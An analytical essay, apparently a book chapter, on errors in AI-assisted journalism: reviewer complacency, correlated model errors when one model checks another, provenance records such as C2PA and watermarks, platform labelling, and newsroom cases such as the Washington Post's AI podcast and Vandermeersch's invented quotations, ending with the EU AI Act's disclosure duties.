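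Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that repeating the experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He points out that the instructions varied in several ways at once. They said that the 85% AI had performed "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% AI had performed "well" with "some mistakes", so the wording may have mattered more than the numbers. He also quotes a popular retelling in which recruiters with the good AI did worse than recruiters with no AI, but Dell'Acqua's figures show them doing slightly better.

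Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment and thinks people should stay out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Recruiters given the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but they overruled it often enough to bring their accuracy down to 74%. Even recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong were right only 85% of the time. The more experienced recruiters gained less from the near-perfect advice than the less experienced ones (11 points against 17), which Dell'Acqua attributes to their habit of thinking for themselves.

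His advice makes sense for the recruiters, who couldn't look up an applicant's mathematics score and had to guess it from a CV, which the AI did better. But an editor with the source open can read what Barrett's book contains, so she can be right where the model is wrong, however good the model is in general. The effect on time is more likely to carry over to newsrooms, because it depends on how much a reviewer trusts the drafts. In the earlier formula, this effect means that the detection rate falls as the model error rate falls.

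### Errors that seldom appear

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, even if they are trying. Psychologists have studied this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first such study, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

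Searchers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they missed fewer in total. If half of 1,000 images contain a target, a 7% miss rate leaves 35 of the 500 targets unfound. If only 1% contain one, a 30% miss rate leaves three of the ten unfound. The miss rate became about four times as high, while targets became 50 times rarer. If fact-checkers behaved the same way, a model that made errors that much rarer would still leave readers much better off. Smaller improvements are less certain to help, because experiments that compare 50% with 1% don't show how much the miss rate would rise if errors became only half as common.

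Like students in a laboratory, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to the low-prevalence effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, in work where as few as 0.3% of cases contain a target.

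Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and tracked how often their minds wandered. They give their conclusion in the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat the problem as a shift in criterion, in which people who seldom find a target come to require more evidence before reporting one. The two causes call for different remedies. Breaks and shorter shifts might help a reviewer whose attention drifts, but they would do little for an attentive reviewer who has become too ready to report that nothing is wrong.

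Most attempts to help people find rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made people report more targets that weren't there. A later paper, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, reports that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones quickly and accurately, although how often a target appeared still affected their performance more than the reward did.

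A newsroom could copy the remedy that worked by planting false quotations in some drafts, telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and removing them all before publication. False alarms would do less harm there than in a hospital, because an editor who wrongly suspects a quotation loses only the minutes it takes to check it. The newsroom could also use the planted errors to estimate its detection rate. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, they probably catch around 70% of real errors of the same kind.

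All of this evidence comes from people judging job applicants or looking at images, so it can only suggest how editors read AI drafts. Checking quotations also differs from visual search, because a screener has to notice a weapon, while an editor can follow a rule to open the source of every quotation. She can still skip the step, but she doesn't have to suspect an error first, and clean prose seldom raises suspicion.

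### Models as checkers

Editors are expensive, so publishers may use another AI model to do the checking. A model can check a thousand quotations without the lapses that boredom causes in people. But models tend to make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found when they had three of them judge pairs of answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If each question had three wrong options, models picking among them at random would match about a third of the time. Some wrong options evidently misled nearly every model.

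If one model gives 100 wrong answers to such questions, a second model can check them by answering the same questions and flagging any difference. If the second model gets half of the questions wrong, it will repeat the first model's answer in about 44 of those 50 cases and miss the error. The check therefore catches about 56 of the 100 errors. If the second model picked its wrong answers at random, it would repeat only about 17 of the first model's answers, and the check would catch about 83 errors.

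Having several models vote does not solve the problem. When the researchers had 15 models vote on each question, the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers conclude that no automatic way of combining the answers could recover these correct ones, and that improvement has to come from better models or from grounding.

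Disagreement among the models can still be useful if a person then checks the answer, rather than letting the models vote. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. If a lawyer looked up the answer whenever any two models disagreed, and always got it right, no more than 1.6% of the final answers would be wrong, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. The lawyer might have to look up many answers, since one weak model is enough to break unanimity. A newsroom would have to choose a panel that disagrees often enough to be informative but not so often that someone has to check everything.

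Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters cuts the squared error by roughly half if their errors correlate at 0.2, but by only about 15% at 0.77, so asking three models adds little to asking one. The comparison with people is a little unfair, because their errors correlate less partly because individuals make more haphazard mistakes.

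Buying the checking model from a different company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the writing model's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Two closely related Llama models, both from Meta, matched on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. These models are old now, so a publisher choosing a checker today could give both of its candidate models a few hundred items with known answers and count how often the checker passes the writing model's mistakes, which the checker's overall accuracy would not show.

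These studies mostly measure models that answer from what they learned in training. A checker that has the source in front of it has an easier task because it only needs to compare two texts. It can correctly judge a quotation from Barrett's book even if it would have invented the same quotation without the source. Retrieval therefore removes one cause of shared errors, but it can add another. If the writer and the checker both find the same unreliable page, they will agree on what it claims, as two models would after reading the blog post about the hot-dog contest.

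### Looking up the words

Some checks need no judgment from a model. A short program can search each cited source for the words a manuscript quotes from it and list the quotations it cannot find. Its mistakes do not depend on how plausible a sentence sounds, so they are unlikely to fall on the same items as the mistakes of the model that wrote the draft. The program would have flagged the two quotations credited to Barrett's book. It would also have correctly flagged the Broussard quotation, because the citation was wrong even though the words were hers. It would have flagged the false half of the McIntyre quotation even though its author found the idea agreeable.

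The program would also reject some good quotations, such as those an editor had shortened or translated, and a person would then have to check them. It also needs the text of the source, which it may not have for a printed book or a private interview. Harbinger recommends that ordinary readers do the same check by hand, clicking every link an AI tool supplies and making sure the exact words appear on the page.

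Exact lookup suits things with a fixed form, such as quotations, case names and web addresses. It cannot detect an accurate quotation that misleads because the sentence after it was left out. It would not have caught Bloomberg's tariff summary either, because a summary can be correct without using any of the article's words. Someone has to read the article to judge whether the summary is right.

Finding a quotation somewhere also does not show that it came from the person named. The New York Times printed the sentence that Swisher never said in the article that exposed it, so a program that searched the whole web would find it under her name on a reputable newspaper's site. For the new edition of his book, Rosenbaum corrected the quotation and texted Swisher to confirm it.

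## What a record of origin can establish

Rosenbaum had to ask Swisher whether she had said the sentence because he had no reliable record of where it came from. People call such a record provenance, but they use the word for at least four things: which tool made a piece of content, who published it, how people and software edited it, and which source supports each claim in it.

Different records would have established different facts about Rosenbaum's book. A record of tools would have shown which paragraphs an AI had written. A publisher's signature would have shown that a copy was genuine. An edit history would have shown when each quotation changed, which could have helped test his belief that AI tools altered them. With a list of sources, an editor would have known which page of Barrett's book to check, but she would still have had to read it herself.

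A record of origin can be accurate even when the content is false. Suppose a newspaper publishes a graphic, made with AI, that gives the closing time of the polls as 9 p.m. when it is actually 8. The newspaper signs the file correctly, so anyone can confirm that it came from the newspaper and hasn't been changed. Meanwhile, a voter photographs the official notice at the polling station with an old phone that doesn't attach a record of origin. Her photo shows the right time, but a reader who trusts the signed graphic over it could arrive too late to vote.

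*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), states that valid provenance "is not proof that the content is true" and that trust in the content depends on trust in whoever signed it. Microsoft helped found the main provenance standard, so it has little reason to understate what the standard can do. *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026) notes that unsigned content is unverified but not necessarily false.

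### How Content Credentials work

That standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares a credential to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file.

When the newspaper's designer exports the polling graphic, her program writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about the graphic, such as the program's name, the date and the fact that she used AI. The program also adds a hash to the manifest, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.

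The newspaper then signs the manifest with a private key, a number that nobody else should have. An outside authority has checked the newspaper's identity and issued a certificate that links the key to the newspaper's name. A reader's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the two hashes match, the graphic is the one the newspaper signed. The software also checks that the signature fits the certificate and that the certificate comes from an authority on its trusted list.

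If somebody later crops the graphic in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, so the file builds up an edit history. A program without that support may drop the manifest or leave it attached to a graphic it no longer matches.

This proves that somebody with the newspaper's key vouched for these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. Some of them may come directly from a camera or an AI tool, but Young and colleagues note that a signer can also attach a manifest to an existing file and give any account of its origin they choose.

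Ordinary copying easily separates the manifest from the file. A screenshot of the graphic shows the same polling hours but has no manifest. Make Influence, a marketing site, says most large social platforms strip the manifest when they compress an uploaded picture, even if they have just read it to decide on their own label. C2PA says its design reveals tampering but does not protect against complete removal of the manifest.

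The record is more likely to survive when one organization controls every step. Canon began selling a signing service for news photographers in May 2026, after a trial with Reuters. According to PhotoWorkout, a photography site, Reuters reported that the record survived from the camera through editing to publication. That helps a picture editor check whether a photograph came from the agency's photographer, but it helps readers less if they see the picture on a platform that removes the record.

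### How a watermark works

A watermark is a pattern inside the content. To watermark an image, software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a matching program looks for the pattern later. The pattern usually holds an identification number or a few facts about the image's origin. Because it is spread across the picture, it can survive compression and mild filtering, though heavier changes may destroy it.

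To mark text, the software has to influence the choice of words. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that other researchers proposed in 2023. Before the model picks each word or piece of a word, the software divides the vocabulary into two lists and nudges the model toward one of them. Readers don't notice, but a program with access to the lists can count how many words came from the favoured one.

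Suppose each list holds half the vocabulary. In text without a watermark, about half of the words will be on the favoured list by chance. If a passage has *n* words and *g* of them are favoured, the program calculates

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2),

which is the number of standard deviations between the count and what chance would give. If 140 of 200 words are favoured, *z* is 5.7, and chance would produce such a high count less than once in ten million passages. If 14 of 20 are favoured, the share is the same but *z* is only 1.8. Chance would produce a count at least that high about 6% of the time, so nobody should accuse a writer on the strength of it. A three-bullet news summary may be too short to test.

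A strong watermark signal is evidence that a particular generator, or another that uses the same watermark, produced the words or pixels. It doesn't show whether the content is true or who published it. The absence of a signal is weaker evidence about origin, since many AI tools add no watermark. Even a strong signal can mislead, because people can imitate a watermark, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* points out.

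Text is harder to mark than images partly because it has few places to hide a mark. A modest photograph has a million pixels, most of which can change slightly without anyone noticing, while a sentence has perhaps 20 words and readers see each one. (Young and colleagues report that pure black-and-white images also lack a robust watermark, presumably for a similar reason.) Some sentences can't vary at all. A model that quotes Barrett correctly has only one sequence of words to choose from, so a weak watermark would leave no trace and a strong one would make the model misquote her. Ding and colleagues make this point about computer code, where the wrong word can break a program.

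People also reword text all the time. A reporter who paraphrases or translates an AI draft removes much of the pattern without meaning to. Signed manifests don't solve this, because a C2PA manifest needs a file format that can hold it, such as a PDF or an Office document, and a paragraph pasted into an email carries only its characters. The Federation of American Scientists suggests searching the web for exact matches and showing readers where else the words appear, as a partial substitute in such cases. This would lead readers to earlier copies of a quotation, including mistaken ones.

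For images, audio and video, Young and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. The watermark holds an identification number, and if a platform strips the manifest, a checker can use the number to find the stored original. This works only if somebody maintains the store and the checker compares both records, which could otherwise contradict each other unnoticed. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) demonstrated files with a valid manifest naming a human author and a watermark pointing to AI. Each record passed its own check because neither check examines the other record.

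### When the signer is the problem

In September 2025, a researcher showed that a flaw in Nikon's camera software let a camera put a valid signature on an AI-generated image. SoftwareSeni's *How to Build C2PA Signing Into a Cloud Media Pipeline* reports that Nikon revoked every C2PA certificate it had issued, which also invalidated the credentials on photographers' genuine pictures. The hash and the signature had worked as designed, but the camera had failed to restrict signing to images it captured.

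Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary offline cameras and recorders in general can't give high-confidence provenance, because their owners have physical access and can tamper with them. They want makers to put the signing key in a protected part of the hardware. Recent versions of the standard give certificates different security levels, so a checking tool could show a picture from a weakly protected camera differently from one signed on a secure server.

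In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the C2PA standard. The team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, concludes that C2PA fails to meet its own security goals and is unreliable where the stakes are high. So a signature is reasonable evidence that a routine news picture came from the agency named on it, but a court or an election office would want further evidence.

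### What platforms keep and show

Readers mostly see these records, if at all, as a small label on a social media post. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested how often the label appears. In October 2025 it reported that only 169 of 516 posts (33%) of AI-generated images and videos on five platforms had a correct label. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, using tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

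The middle column of the table gives the March results. The last column is a calculation of how strongly a missing label indicates that a post is genuine, assuming that half of all posts are AI-generated and that platforms never label a genuine post by mistake.

| Platform | AI posts with a label | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 25% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 25% |
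| YouTube | about 50% | 33% |
| TikTok | about a third | 40% |
| Instagram | 14% | 46% |

On Instagram, then, a missing label would lower the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 46%, so a user who assumed unlabelled pictures were real would be wrong nearly half the time.

Much of the failure came from mismatched formats. Google's and OpenAI's tools write C2PA manifests, while Meta's writes an older kind of metadata. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, explains that LinkedIn reads C2PA manifests but not the older metadata, so it recognized everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest reads both, but it could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. Each platform therefore missed one company out of three and scored 67%. A more accurate image generator would not have changed these scores. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both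 kinds of metadata, and California law is due to require large platforms to display such records from January 2027.

Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that detection systems on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack have flagged work by people who pride themselves on not using AI. The last column of the table is therefore too favorable to the platforms, because it doesn't account for these errors.

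Someone who suspects that unlabeled content is AI-generated can try a checking tool. Google and OpenAI offer one each, and the EBU reports that OpenAI has adopted SynthID, Google's watermark, for material from its own tools. But when Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies in August 2026, it found them for only six, and it fooled all but one of them.

Records on genuine photographs are rarer still. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page shows that a July 2026 crawl found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Rejecting unsigned pictures would therefore mean rejecting nearly every real one. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data can count against a file, which would be unfair to the voter with the old phone.

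### Anchored claims and correct claims

None of these records covers the fourth sense of provenance, the source behind each claim. *CANONIC* (Hadley, 2026) proposes making that source a condition of entry to a collection. Its software admits a claim only if the collection defines the claim's terms, the claim points to recorded evidence, and the evidence falls within a stated period. The software does not check whether a person or an AI wrote the claim. Hadley compares it to a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The software will accept a false claim that points to false evidence, just as a compiler will accept a correctly written program that computes the wrong answer.

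On 480 synthetic passages, Hadley found almost no correlation (−0.01) between which passages his software admitted and which were reliable. Three AI models had labeled the passages for reliability from the prose alone, so this result compares the software with the models' judgments, not with checked facts. Hadley also gave the models abstracts of real papers that journals had retracted for fraud, which provided an independent check. The models flagged none of them, because the fraud was in the data and the prose looked like ordinary science. The whole set of real-world items had only 47 entries. To his credit, Hadley published these results even though they reflect poorly on his system, and he now claims only that it makes content accountable.

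Ding and colleagues survey AI-written reports of software security flaws, many of which describe flaws that don't exist. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many that by mid-2025 about 20% of the reports to their reward scheme were worthless AI output and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026 cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the scheme. Ding and colleagues argue that finding out who or what wrote a report is the wrong response. A tired human analyst can write an equally worthless one, and an AI report that survives testing is useful. Requiring researchers to sign their reports would show who sent them but not whether the flaws are real.

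Hadley disagrees with Ding and colleagues less than it seems, because they use the word "provenance" differently. Ding and colleagues mostly use it to mean whether a human or a machine produced the text, while Hadley uses it to mean the evidence behind a claim. Both agree that authorship does not settle whether a claim is sound. C2PA (2025) uses the word in a third sense, to mean the facts about a file's history.

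Ding and colleagues need something like Hadley's anchors. They propose to score a report by listing the conditions that must hold for the flaw to be real and counting how many the report supports with concrete evidence, such as a line of code or a record of the program running. A report that gives evidence for three of four conditions scores 0.75. A tester can examine the evidence only after that.

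They are right that once somebody has tested a claim, knowing its origin adds nothing. A maintainer who runs the supplied attack and sees the program crash doesn't need to know who wrote it. Hadley is right about the time it takes to get that far. Looking up 40 quotations takes an afternoon if the manuscript names their sources. If it doesn't, and finding each source takes another 20 minutes, the check takes two working days, and a busy editor will probably skip it.

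Many claims in news also can't be tested by running them, as a program can. If a reporter writes that two ministers quarrelled in a private meeting, an editor can't repeat the meeting. She has to ask who told the reporter and whether that person was in the room, so the origin of the claim is most of the evidence for it. But a strict rule about sources can reject true claims. The best of Hadley's automatic checks in an unfamiliar field looked for stored evidence that supported each claim, and it rejected 72% of the true claims when the collection held no independent support for them. A scoop also lacks independent support, so a newsroom that required a source for every statement would have to accept interview notes as well as published pages.

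### Newspapers that don't say

The origin of a text may show an editor where to look first, even if it doesn't settle whether the text is true. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a program that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text, classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed.

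Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but the total doesn't depend much on the company's claims about false alarms. The team also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, and it flagged five. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. A second detector agreed on 78% of the articles that Pangram flagged in a test sample. The researchers think the disagreements probably reflect how the two programs treat mixed text, where it is also hardest to know what the AI did.

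The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under stated conditions and two banned it. Smaller papers used AI more. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation under 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

They also checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. AI may not explain the whole gap, since a small newspaper that relies on AI may also have fewer editors.

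If those rates held across the whole collection, 1,000 articles would include about 52 AI-generated ones, 21 of them with a hallucinated claim, and about 908 human-written ones, 45 of them with such a claim. An editor with time to check 52 articles would find about 21 faulty ones if she chose the AI-generated articles, but only two or three if she chose from the human-written ones. Origin is useful for deciding what to check first, and Ding and colleagues overlook this in their argument. But a reader who distrusted only the AI-generated articles would still believe the 45 faulty human-written ones, which are more than twice as numerous as the faulty AI-generated ones.

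A single label for a whole article can also fail to show which part is AI-generated. Russell and colleagues describe a story that the detector classed as human-written although it contained an AI-generated quotation. The person quoted had probably used AI to write a statement for the reporter. The labels "Written by our staff" and "contains AI-generated text" would both be true of that story.

### Whether readers use the record

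A link to a source protects readers only if they follow it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that, in the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2026, 4% of people in 27 markets always or often clicked from AI chatbots to the original sources. The figure was 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

The Decoder bases its conclusion that almost nobody clicks on a figure of 4%, which is a share of everyone in the survey, including the many who never get news from a chatbot. Only about 10% of people worldwide use one for news in a given week. If all the frequent clickers came from that group, they would make up about 40% of it. That estimate is very rough, because the two figures cover different sets of countries and people may overstate how often they check, but it suggests that chatbot users are less careless than the 4% implies.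 Of those who click, 44% say they do so to verify facts, a larger share than among people who click from search engines or social media.

A link is useful only if its source supports the answer, and many of the links in Google's AI Overviews did not fully support the answers above them. Readers also won't use a record they don't notice. A reporter for The Verge who had covered content credentials for three years admits that it took her weeks to realize that every video from OpenAI's Sora contained them.

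Readers can see labels without clicking, but labels seem to affect trust more than belief. Russell and colleagues summarize experiments in which readers usually found identical content less credible when they knew that AI had helped write it. In other experiments, labels often didn't make the content less persuasive. Both results can be true because a reader can think less of an opinion piece after seeing the label and still move toward its conclusion. If the piece makes a false claim, the label would then reduce trust in the newspaper without correcting the reader's mistake.

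Accurate articles don't deserve this loss of trust. In Russell and colleagues' sample, 59 of the 100 AI-generated articles had no hallucinated claims, and a bare "AI-generated" label would cast the same doubt on them as on the other 41. The loss of trust also gives newspapers a reason not to disclose AI use, since disclosure hurts their credibility and undisclosed use does so only if somebody finds out. EU law includes a duty to mark AI-generated content, but a mark that says only that AI was used would still not show readers which articles are accurate.

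A more detailed record might help. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, says the statement "AI was used" is often true but weak, because it covers everything from a spelling check to a whole chapter. The paper proposes that writers record, for each section or even paragraph, what the AI contributed and how a person reviewed it. A news summary could have a label such as "AI draft, compared with the article by an editor at 9:40; article updated at 11:15". If readers read a label that long, it would warn them that the summary might be out of date, as with the revised injury count.

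## Who decides to publish and who answers for errors

A label saying that an editor checked a draft against the article is true only if somebody gave an editor that job. Governance consists of four such decisions: whether to release a tool or a text, what people must check first, who signs off, and what happens after an error. Some people who think safety depends on the system would say that these decisions, not the model, determine how reliable published content is. If two newspapers use the same model but only one checks each summary against its article, the other will publish more errors, and the difference can't be due to the model.

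That example holds the model fixed, so it shows that the decisions matter but can't rule out that the model matters too. A fairer test is to ask whether different decisions would have prevented real failures, and whether a more accurate model would have prevented them under the same decisions.

### A launch after failed tests

In December 2025 the Washington Post added "Your Personal Podcast" to its app. AI turns the paper's reporting into a script, and listeners choose the topics, length and AI hosts. Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that staff found mistakes within 48 hours. Some were only mispronunciations, but the podcasts also invented quotations, misattributed others, and presented a source's opinion as the paper's own.

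The Post had good reason to expect this. Testers judged scripts in three rounds before the launch, and between 68% and 84% failed. Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’* that the internal review concluded further small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product review team recommended releasing the tool anyway, with a label warning that it was unfinished and could make errors.

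Most of what the podcasts said could have been true despite these failure rates, because the Post told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and one bad sentence was presumably enough. If each script makes 30 claims and each claim has a 4% chance of a problem, about 71% of scripts will have at least one problem. But the tool was still far from ready. In this example, the rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.35%, less than a tenth of the original rate, for only 10% of scripts to fail.

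According to the review, adjusting the prompt was unlikely to achieve that. A much better model might have, and so might an editor who checked every script. But personalization makes checking every script impractical, because listeners with different settings get different scripts. The Post could have offered a few shared episodes a day and had an editor check those. Instead it chose a design that editors could hardly check, and released it knowing that most test scripts had failed.

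A spokesperson replied that the podcast was in beta, a public trial, and that this is how companies develop digital products. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the Post planned to carry on. The defence works well for a faulty button, which is easy to notice and does listeners little harm, but it works badly for an invented quotation, which sounds real and harms somebody who never agreed to take part in a trial.

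The Post's product staff and its editors also disagreed about what was acceptable. Some on the product side saw the errors as a normal part of a rollout, while the head of standards, Karen Pensiero, called them "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote that a serious paper would withdraw the tool immediately. The Post had the information it needed from its tests, so its failure was deciding to release the tool.

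### A rule without a check

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and later ran the Irish branch of Mediahuis, the Belgian group that owns NRC. He then became a Mediahuis fellow and wrote a newsletter about journalism, including its use of AI. In March 2026 NRC reported that 15 of his 53 posts contained quotations that did not appear in the publications he cited. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed they had not made the statements, according to The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026).

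Vandermeersch wrote in *I am admitting my mistake* that he had summarized reports with tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, then written from the summaries without checking them. He had often warned colleagues about this mistake, and he blamed it partly on how tempting the quotations were. He also admitted that he had known some of the quotations were wrong and had not corrected them.

Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. Its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said that the group had strict rules on AI and considered "diligence, human oversight and transparency" essential. But a requirement for human oversight is empty unless it specifies who must provide it and what they must do. If the writer counts as the human, the only oversight may come from one person who trusts the summary. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote*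 (2026) reports that some of the posts also ran in the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph. Both papers later took them down, so their checks before publication, if any, were not enough.

A more useful rule would require a link or recording for every quotation, and require someone other than the writer to open it before publication. Managers can check whether people follow such a rule. They could also have looked up every quotation in a sample of the posts already online. Five posts chosen at random would have had an 83% chance of including at least one of the 15 bad ones.

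A check after publication exposed the problem and took up other people's time. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, grew suspicious of a piece about a special issue of Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Vandermeersch had presented quotations from eight people as coming from the issue, but none of the eight appeared in it. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the eight describes the time spent searching for a remark about "immersive knowledge" that the author had apparently never made. Vandermeersch wrote that he should have presented the quotations as paraphrases. The CJR author objects that there were no original words to paraphrase.

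### What single errors and lists can show

The Daily Beast took more care than the Post seems to have taken, but an error still got through. It used AI to write its 150-word news summaries, which it calls "cheats", and Arana describes the project as an experiment with guardrails.

One published error is very little evidence of how good the safeguards were. Suppose 5% of the AI's drafts contained an error. If the Beast published 400 summaries, about 20 drafts were faulty and the safeguards caught 19 of them, or 95%. If it published 20 summaries, about one draft was faulty and the safeguards caught nothing. An editor deciding whether to copy the experiment would need to know how many summaries the Beast published and how many errors staff corrected before publication.

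A list of errors has the same limitation. Tobitt's tracker of AI failures for Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, covers a wide range of cases. News outlets quoted a supposed art therapist more than 30 times in a few months, on subjects from "crying therapy" to the wall colour that calms a dog. A service that connects reporters with experts then removed her profile because her details were false. The Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written opinion column by an author who was not who they claimed to be, and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. The opinion editor told readers that "the mistake was mine", according to the April version of the tracker (Press Gazette, 2026).

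Like the database of court cases with invented citations, the tracker gives no failure rate, because it omits AI-assisted articles that had no problem. It probably also covers well-known outlets more thoroughly than obscure ones.

The tracker is better evidence of the kinds of failure that happen. For example, sign-off can become a formality. Brown Brothers Media, which owns Space Daily and other sites, admitted to using bylines of people who did not exist. It now says human editors review and approve every article, but the magazine Futurism found bylines that apparently belonged to real people on an implausible number of stories a week. If an editor approves 60 articles in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, which is enough to skim it but not to look up its sources.

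### What a more accurate model would have changed

Reliability does not depend on governance alone, because a better model would have prevented some of these errors even under the same rules. If Vandermeersch's tools had returned only real quotations, his failure to check them would have done no harm. If 2% of the Post's test scripts had failed instead of 68% or more, releasing the podcast with a warning would have been much more reasonable.

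Somebody needed to confirm who the author was, both in the cases of false identity and at Cleveland.com, which put a reporter's name on a story she had never seen. A better model would not have prevented either problem. An editor who commissions a column from an invented person has a problem even if every fact in the column is right, and a better writing tool makes the invented person more convincing.

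A publisher can also decline to use a good tool. The Financial Times' code bars its journalists by default from using generative AI to write article text, and allows exceptions only under set conditions and with approval. This applies however accurate the model is. But a written ban still has to be enforced. The Financial Times published a Harvard economist's column before learning that he had condensed it with AI, and the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against its policy.

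A newsroom that could enforce a complete ban on AI would publish no AI errors, but it would get no benefit from AI either. A newsroom that wants the benefits has to pay for checking, and how much it needs depends partly on the model. A tool that summarizes one article can be fairly inaccurate and still useful, because an editor can compare its few sentences with the source. A podcast that differs for each listener needs a far more accurate model, because the newsroom can't hire enough editors to check every version.

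### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Newsroom rules bind only the newsroom, while legislation can also bind the companies that supply its tools. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes, and for AI systems, which are roughly the products companies build from them.

A company that offers a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, and give other companies the information they need to build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most powerful models have to do more, including testing them against attack and reporting serious incidents.

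For systems, the duties depend mainly on the intended use. Software that ranks job applicants counts as "high-risk", so its provider must meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A tool that summarizes the news usually doesn't count as high-risk. Its provider and users mainly have to follow Article 50, which requires transparency but doesn't require the summaries to be true.

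Article 50 of the EU AI Act assigns separate duties to the company that supplies a generator and the organization that uses it. The supplier must mark AI-made text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize them, for example with a watermark. The organization must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events. It must also disclose when text it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest is AI-generated.

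The duty to disclose AI-generated text has an exception that matters a great deal to newspapers. A publisher need not label text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception gives readers somebody to hold to account, which may be more useful to them than an "AI-generated" label. It also spares accurate, carefully edited articles the loss of trust that such labels cause.

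Its weakness is that "human review" can mean very different things. One editor might compare every statement in a summary with the article, while another only corrects the style, as the editors of Rosenbaum's book seem to have done with many of its quotations. If both kinds of review qualify, a publisher can avoid the label without checking any facts. Mediahuis's demand for "human oversight" was vague in the same way. Regulators could fix this by asking publishers for a record of who checked the text and against which sources.

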